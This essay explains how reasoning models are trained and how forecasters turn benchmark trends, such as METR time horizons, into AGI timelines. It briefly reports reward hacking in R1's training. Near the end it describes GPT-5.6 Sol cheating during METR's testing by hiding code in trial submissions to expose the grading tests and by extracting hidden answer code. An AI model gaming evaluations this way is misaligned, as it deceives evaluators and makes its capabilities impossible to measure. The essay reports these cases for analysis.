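The formula for the advantage A of an answer with reward r is:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

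Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, the rewards would be the same and the model would learn nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model gets right sometimes but not always.

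Guo and colleagues also limited how much the model could change at once. They capped how much any single update could change an answer's probability, and they penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which they replaced every 400 steps.

The training graded only the final answer, so if a response contained a bad step but ended in the right number, the training reinforced the bad step too. Over millions of responses this matters less, because habits that usually lead to right answers, such as checking a result, are rewarded more often than habits that don't.

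R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million answers. The researchers tracked its progress on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, in which every answer is a number. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when they took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it rechecked its work or tried a different approach more often. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The researchers had not asked for long answers, but they raised the maximum length late in training, and the score jumped when they did.

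R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek made the finished product, R1, by adding thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning and some ordinary fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and did better than about 96% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

The method depends on a reliable checker. No program can mark an essay as right or wrong, so developers have to use another model to grade it, and the model in training may learn to get higher grades without writing better essays, which is called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues observed this, and limited rewards based on a model's grades to the last 400 steps of R1's final stage of training. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because testing a change to a large program takes a long time, and R1 was not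 much better at it than DeepSeek's ordinary model.

### Test-time compute

Each token a model writes takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens uses about 100 times as much as one that answers in 100. Researchers call the computation used to produce answers test-time compute, or inference compute, to distinguish it from the compute used in training. Developers can also use more of it by having a model answer the same question many times and choosing the most common answer, or the one a separate scoring program rates highest.

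OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on the AIME against the compute used for its reinforcement learning, and also against its test-time compute. Accuracy rises steadily in both charts, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each step along it multiplies the compute. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reads the training chart as more or less a straight line and the gain in the test-time chart as at least as large. A straight line on such a chart means:

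accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Suppose b is 20 and a model scores 30% when an answer costs one cent. It would score 50% at ten cents, 70% at a dollar and 90% at ten dollars. The first 20-point gain adds nine cents to the cost of an answer, and the last adds nine dollars. The line has to flatten eventually, since no model can score above 100%.

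o1 did much better with more test-time compute. On the AIME it scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000. GPT-4o scored 12%. OpenAI also gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, it scored 213 points and placed around the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

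GPT-4o ranked at the 11th percentile on Codeforces, and o1 reached the 89th. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, o1 did better than experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited. The gain was smaller on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that GPT-4 had already done well on, where o1 scored 91% against 88% for GPT-4o. People who compared answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1 preferred the early o1 for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

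### The o3 results

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* describes o1's scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as only modest and asks why they were so far below its results in mathematics and programming. Three months after o1, in December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3. It scored 75.7% on the puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet called this a surprising step up and wrote that nobody could have got such results by giving GPT-4 more compute.

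The second setting used about 172 times as much compute as the first and added about 12 points, or roughly five points for each tenfold increase. The cost in dollars is less certain, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gives an original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate for the expensive setting rose from about $3,000 a puzzle to possibly $30,000. ARC Prize later used the price of a related model and settled on $26 a puzzle for the cheaper setting and $4,560 for the expensive one, compared with the $5 or so a puzzle it had paid people.

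OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize could not say how much that had helped, because it had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI released a different version of o3 to the public in April 2025.

OpenAI's other headline result for o3 was on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take researchers hours or days. Earlier models could solve hardly any of them, and OpenAI claimed that o3 solved about 25%. Epoch AI, which developed the test, ran o3 itself in April 2025 and got a score of around 10%, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. OpenAI attributed the gap to having tuned the released model for speed. Scores from this period also come from two versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* distinguishes a set of 180 problems from a later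 set of 290.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to part of it, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that, under their agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. These facts are a good reason to prefer Epoch AI's figure of 10%, which was still a large improvement, but they do not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

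### Why this moved forecasts

Until 2024, the argument that more compute would lead to transformative AI rested mainly on pretraining. Someone who expected pretraining to run out of text, money or useful gains could reasonably expect progress to slow. Reasoning models gave developers another way to turn compute into ability, which they could combine with pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also had room to grow quickly, because developers had used so little of it. If it uses 1% of a model's training compute, a company can increase it a hundredfold and only about double the total, whereas a hundredfold increase in pretraining would multiply the total by about a hundred.

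The gains came in skills where language models had been weakest. Nostalgebraist had predicted in 2021 that larger models would remain bad at reasoning compared with their other abilities. That described GPT-4o reasonably well, since it could discuss calculus but failed most AIME problems. Cotra's 2022 update had allowed for a route to transformative AI through training on code. R1 showed that a similar approach worked for contest problems, so forecasters who had thought that route unlikely had good reason to shorten their timelines.

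Contest problems are very different from real jobs because they are short, include all the information needed, and have known answers. The results were much better evidence that AI would soon do well on checkable technical tasks than that it would soon run a company or a laboratory.

### Does the training add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this kind of reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already have produced, rather than teaching it to solve anything new. If so, the gains should stop once the model reliably finds all of those solutions.

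They tested this with a measure called pass@k. The model answers each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if any of the answers is right. If a model has a chance p of getting a problem right on each attempt, its chance of solving it in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. A high score at large k shows that a model can sometimes find a solution, even if it usually doesn't.

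The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the score with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell. Training had made the model more consistent, but the model had also lost some of its less common approaches.

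An untrained model might do well on this test by lucky guessing, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems. It had correctly answered 25 of the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. Guessing can't explain the coding results either, because a program has to pass every test.

The advantage formula gives a reason to expect this pattern. A problem the model never solves produces no learning signal, so training can only reinforce solutions the model already finds occasionally. DeepSeek's researchers similarly credited the pretrained model with much of R1's potential. The pretrained model's training text contained a lot of maths and code, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models.

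Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result weakens the case for short timelines less than it may seem to. Someone who needs one right answer gets little from 256 attempts unless she can tell which one is right. Consistency also matters more as tasks get longer. On a task with 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of the time. The models they studied also had plenty of room to improve, since across six training algorithms, the trained model's score with one attempt was over 40 points below the untrained model's score with 256.

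The study also covered fairly small models and modest amounts of training. When the researchers had the model write 32 answers per question instead of eight, its score with many attempts rose slightly, and they left open whether much more training could take it past the original model. They found that a small model did gain new abilities when it learned from a stronger model's written solutions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* disagrees with the general conclusion, arguing that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees, for a particular kind of training. The finding therefore seems fairly secure for the small public models of early 2025, but it's weak evidence about the limits of the much larger training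 runs that followed.

### The cost of reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, accepts that the gains are real but doubts that companies can keep paying for them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that a gain which takes 100 times more test-time compute would typically take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The straight line for reinforcement learning described above therefore has half the slope of the line for test-time compute. If a tenfold increase in test-time compute adds 20 points, the same increase in reinforcement learning adds 10.

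Companies could afford such increases at first because they started from almost nothing. Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon, so most later gains from this approach would have to come from longer reasoning. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but it pays for reasoning each time someone asks a question. o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $5 for a person.

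How much this cost pushes back a forecast date depends on the milestone. It matters a lot for when AI will do most paid work, since employers will compare it with wages. It matters less for when AI will first be able to do a piece of AI research, because a company could decide that a few very expensive answers were worth the money.

Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already do a task with enough test-time compute, using more test-time compute often seems more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. But it points out that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3.

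Later results on ARC-AGI-1 support the point about prices. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. The model, which was out by March 2026, scored higher than o3's expensive setting and was almost 9,000 times cheaper. Some of the drop in price may be specific to these puzzles, since companies had years to practise on similar ones. Ord could also reply that the newest abilities may stay expensive even while older ones get cheap. Timelines would then have to include a gap between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide use, but this example suggests the gap could be little more than a year.

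### How long the hard tests lasted

ARC Prize had started work on a harder set of puzzles before o3 appeared. Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on them even with a lot of compute. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gave an estimated 4% for o3 in its cheaper setting and 0.3% for R1. o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in the same setting, so much of its performance did not carry over to slightly harder puzzles in the same format.

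The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It uses interactive environments instead of grids, and people can solve every environment. Six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model. Tier 4, a set of especially hard problems in FrontierMath, dates from July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated.

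| Test | Early best score | Later score | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | OpenAI had trained o3 on public practice puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 4%, an estimate (o3, March 2025) | Followed by ARC-AGI-3 after a year | The o3 figure is for its cheaper setting |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Epoch AI corrected or removed many problems in between |
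| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Different supporting software gives 99.9% |

The two figures for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same day but from different test harnesses, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize got 62.7% with a harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The lower figure is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one may better reflect what customers could get from the product, since they can use those features too.

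Errors in FrontierMath held scores down, because a model can't get credit for solving a problem if the official answer is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. These errors explain only a small part of the rise in scores. At least 31 of the original problems needed no correction, and the best model of July 2025 solved only two or three of the 50.

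Tests that took years to make lasted between six and fourteen months, whereas pretraining alone had failed to beat ARC-AGI-1 for four years. But models beat a test sooner when companies target it, and designers choose problems near the edge of what current models can do. A run of beaten tests therefore shows that AI is improving, but not how fast. Forecasters need a scale that stays the same while the tests change to measure that speed.

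### Measuring the acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt at such a scale. According to Todd, it combines 37 benchmarks into one number per model. A simple average would not work because nobody has run every model on every benchmark, and a model tested only on hard benchmarks would look worse than one tested only on easy ones.

Statisticians who compare pupils on different exams have the same problem, and they solve it with item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a separate index of maths benchmarks, which it scaled to match the ECI. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

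P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model with ability 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 3. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known results at once. Because some models took both old and new tests, the computer can place GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same scale even if they mostly took different tests.

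The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. A gain from 130 to 140 counts as equal to one from 140 to 150 only because of the formula, and a different formula might make the same history look more or less like an acceleration. The mix of tests also affects the scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and Todd's best guess is that it contains more coding and agent tasks, while the ECI depends more on advanced maths.

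In April 2026, Epoch AI used four measures to test whether progress had sped up: the ECI, the maths index, the length of software task that AI agents can complete, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and the rest bent upwards. The steepest kind reaches infinity on a particular date.

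A flexible curve can always fit the past well, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked the curve's predictions for the next six months. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the check each time, until the data ran out.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Using separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump in ability and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The result held when Epoch AI changed how it selected the models.

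WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of maths and programming, where programs can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

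The link between the faster trend and reasoning models is plausible but not certain. As Epoch AI notes, companies increased reinforcement learning, test-time compute and written reasoning within the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects. Todd reports that the faster trend began in early 2024, several months before o1, though with so few models the date could easily be off by that much. The analysts who drew separate trend lines for reasoning models in 2026 already knew that such models had mattered, and a forecaster in June 2024 could not have used those lines.

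Several of the upward-bending curves fit almost as well as the two lines, so the study doesn't establish how fast progress will be from here. Someone who expected a milestone in 12 years at the old rate would expect it in four to six years if progress is two to three times as fast, and sooner if it keeps accelerating. But the shorter estimate applies only if the milestone depends on the skills in which progress sped up. The estimate for a machine that can do any programming task might fall from 12 years to five, while the estimate for one that can manage a building site might not change.

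## How does the length of task an AI agent can finish become a date?

Nobody can say which score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would amount to transformative AI, because the scores have no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, instead measures progress by how long tasks take people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. A forecaster can choose a length that would matter, such as a month of work, and calculate when the trend will reach it.

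### How an agent keeps track of its work

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the software that runs an agent, called a scaffold, sends it the record of earlier actions and results with every new request. Early mistakes stay in that record, and on a long task the model has to detect them and recover.

Early agents were bad at this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, went through 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, and in 12 of them the agent had kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only 2 of 32 failures by the reasoning model o1 were of this kind, although in 16 it gave up too soon. (o1's failures came on harder tasks, since it could do more of the easy ones.)

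### METR's method

The same paper introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. Its 170 tasks came from three sets:

- 66 very short tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script.
- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take between a minute and 30 hours. One is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and another is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).
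- Seven machine-learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of the tasks. The professionals had about five years of experience on average, and their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

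Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR converted every result to a pass or a fail. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve that relates the chance of success p to the logarithm of the task's length t. It simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one. The formula also gives the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time:

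80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The curve is similar to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because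 a thousand people could split them up.

### The trend from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Version of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Original paper |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 |
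| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Corrected, March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | May 2026 |

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizons had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. They trusted this pace more than any single model's horizon, because if the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long but the slope hardly changes.

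In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised measurement called Time Horizon 1.1. It expanded the set of tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
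|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old values for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The competing figures of about seven months, about four months and 89 days come from the same project and differ mainly in how far back the trend line goes.

METR made a second revision in March. Its curve-fitting had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves a little too shallow and lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The same post shows that the fits can behave oddly near the top of the range. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and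 the fit accounts for those failures with a shallower curve. That curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

Forecasters have reason to distrust the 89-day doubling time, even though it describes the most recent models. It depends on few of them, and changing the tasks alone moved it by 20 days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also drops the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It finds that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, so the 89-day figure includes rapid progress through this easier range.

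However, the doubling time did not return to seven months once models were past that stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, horizons grew from one hour to 12 in just under a year, or one doubling every three months or so. METR also tried correcting Opus 4.6's horizon for errors in the human times, which gave 7 hours 38 minutes and still implies a doubling time of just under four months. Four months therefore seems the best single estimate for 2025 and early 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so fast.

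### Working out a date

Dividing the target task length by the current horizon and taking the base-2 logarithm of the result gives the number of doublings still needed. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait.

Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, or 167 hours, as their target. New employees typically start to be useful after about a month, so they reasoned that an AI with a one-month horizon might learn a job as a person does. Going from 16 hours to 167 is an increase of about 10.4 times, or 3.4 doublings. Counting from spring 2026, that would take about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days (early 2027), 14 months if it doubles every four months (mid-2027), and 24 months if it doubles every seven months (spring 2028).

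The 2025 paper's central estimate was mid-2029. Even with the paper's seven-month doubling time, the date is now more than a year earlier, because the models of early 2026 could already finish longer tasks than its trend predicted.

The date depends as much on the target as on the pace. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, roughly 70 minutes, was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. The table gives the wait in months, assuming that the tenfold gap also holds for the starting point.

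| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours), 50% success | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| One working month (167 hours), 50% success | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| One working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| One working month, 80% success | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| One working year, 80% success | 30 | 41 | 72 |

A forecaster who asks for a month of work at 50% reliability and uses the fastest trend gets early 2027, while one who asks for a year of work at 80% reliability and uses the slowest gets 2032, even if both accept all of METR's measurements. The tenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is probably too wide, though, because it partly reflects those shallow curves. When METR removed the failures on easy tasks, Opus 4.6's horizons were 9 hours at 50% and a little over 2 hours at 80%, which is closer to the gap in the original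 paper. With a fivefold gap, moving from 50% to 80% reliability takes 2.3 doublings instead of 3.3.

Errors in the current horizon move the date less than one might expect. If the true horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, the date is later by one doubling time, or three to seven months. Even a tenfold error moves it by at most about two years. The same arithmetic limited the effect of errors in Cotra's compute estimates on her forecast.

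But the arithmetic doesn't determine which task length to aim for. An exponential curve eventually reaches any finite length but never an infinite one, and Kwa and colleagues point out that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. Dating AGI therefore requires either choosing a finite length that is near enough or assuming that growth is faster than exponential. *METR Time Horizons* goes from tenfold annual growth to a median of three years for AGI, and the AI Futures Project uses the horizon as one input to its date for an Automated Coder. Both rely on a judgement about what horizon corresponds to the milestone, which can't be checked against METR's data.

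Extrapolations like these can also turn out too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* studies a different horizon, for problems that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. The team's earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra came out that September, and the paper puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The test tasks had become too easy to give a precise figure, but even the bottom of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, was above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

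### From software tasks to AGI

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers, so progress on them may be faster than on other work.

To test part of this worry, Kwa and colleagues at METR scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks. But they improved at about the same rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, which suggests that messiness delays AI progress but doesn't stop it. The test is limited because even the messier tasks were scored automatically, which real work rarely is. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole and not only by automatic checks.

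METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Those horizons also grew exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a job needs a skill in which the horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software. That skill will reach any given length 6.6 doublings later, which is over two years if each doubling takes four months and almost four years if it takes seven. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the slowest skill, and the trend in software is little help in predicting it.

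The people METR timed also had no prior context for each task. In a small experiment with repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. METR therefore advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. A company that wants to replace its experienced staff would need task length to double another 2.3 to 4.2 times, which would take 9 to 17 months at the four-month pace, unless agents learn to pick up context on the job.

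Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and argues that METR based its results on a tiny, biased sample of the researchers' peers. A biased sample would affect the horizons more than the trend. In the pseudonymous re-analysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its longer tasks to its stronger people. This remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to find out.

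The most important readings on METR's chart depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range from one to four hours, which decided the results for most of 2025, and notes that many were security contests and machine-learning exercises. AI companies train their models on such work for commercial reasons, so a model could gain a lot on the chart by completing one or two more of these tasks, without improving much at anything else. Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the model's horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the model is just good at optimisation problems, and most of the tasks behind the difference were of that kind. Even if METR is right, a handful of problems accounted for almost five hours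 of the headline figure.

A more basic objection is that difficulty may not be measurable in hours at all. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives the example of discovering the laws of electromagnetism and doubts that such difficulties can be expressed in a common unit of time. It accepts that the measure could still track particular abilities. METR is mainly interested in one of these, the ability to do AI research, and a software horizon is much better suited to tracking that than to forecasting AGI in general. If automating AI research is enough to bring about the rest, as Cotra argued in 2022, the narrowness of METR's tasks matters less.

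*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares the chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam finds that agents complete much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from METR's data suggest, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than predicted between June and October 2026. These findings are the most direct challenge to the extrapolation because they concern real work at a company trying to automate research. The data covers only a few months, though, and little of it comes from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

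METR largely agrees that time horizons are weak evidence about AGI. In a January 2026 post on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors stood by the core results but wrote that many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR's public page gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs: the comparison is with people who lack context, the tasks cover few fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Time horizons are stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will remain unable to handle a day's programming for many years, since AI went from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours in about two years.

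Ord, who doubts that companies can keep paying for reasoning, points out that the horizon could grow because developers spend more on each task. If spending grows faster than task length, he argues, the newest agents become less competitive with people even as the horizon grows. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, replies that agents now cost more to run because they finish longer tasks. It estimates that running a model on a task at its 50% horizon costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share has not grown. If that is right, cost is not yet holding back automation of the kind of work METR tests.

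### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, and people had timed only 5 of the 31 longest. The other 26 lengths are estimates, and METR thinks a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of four. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

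A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release but could hardly produce a number, because it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the agent hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also published results under two other scoring rules.

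| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doublings left to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.9 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.2 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | None |

All three rules have a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative to METR. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of rule alone determines whether a one-month horizon is more than a year away or has already been reached.

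METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is sensible, but it uses the trend to interpret the measurement, so the result can't also be used to test the trend.

### Measuring in dollars

Pass-or-fail scoring discards information, and a time horizon doesn't specify how much an agent may spend. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed an alternative called the expenditure horizon. An agent and a person each get the same budget to improve something, such as the speed of a program, and a graph plots the improvement each achieves against the money spent. Agents tend to make quick gains and then stall, while people start slowly but keep improving. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross, above which the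 person achieves more for the same money.

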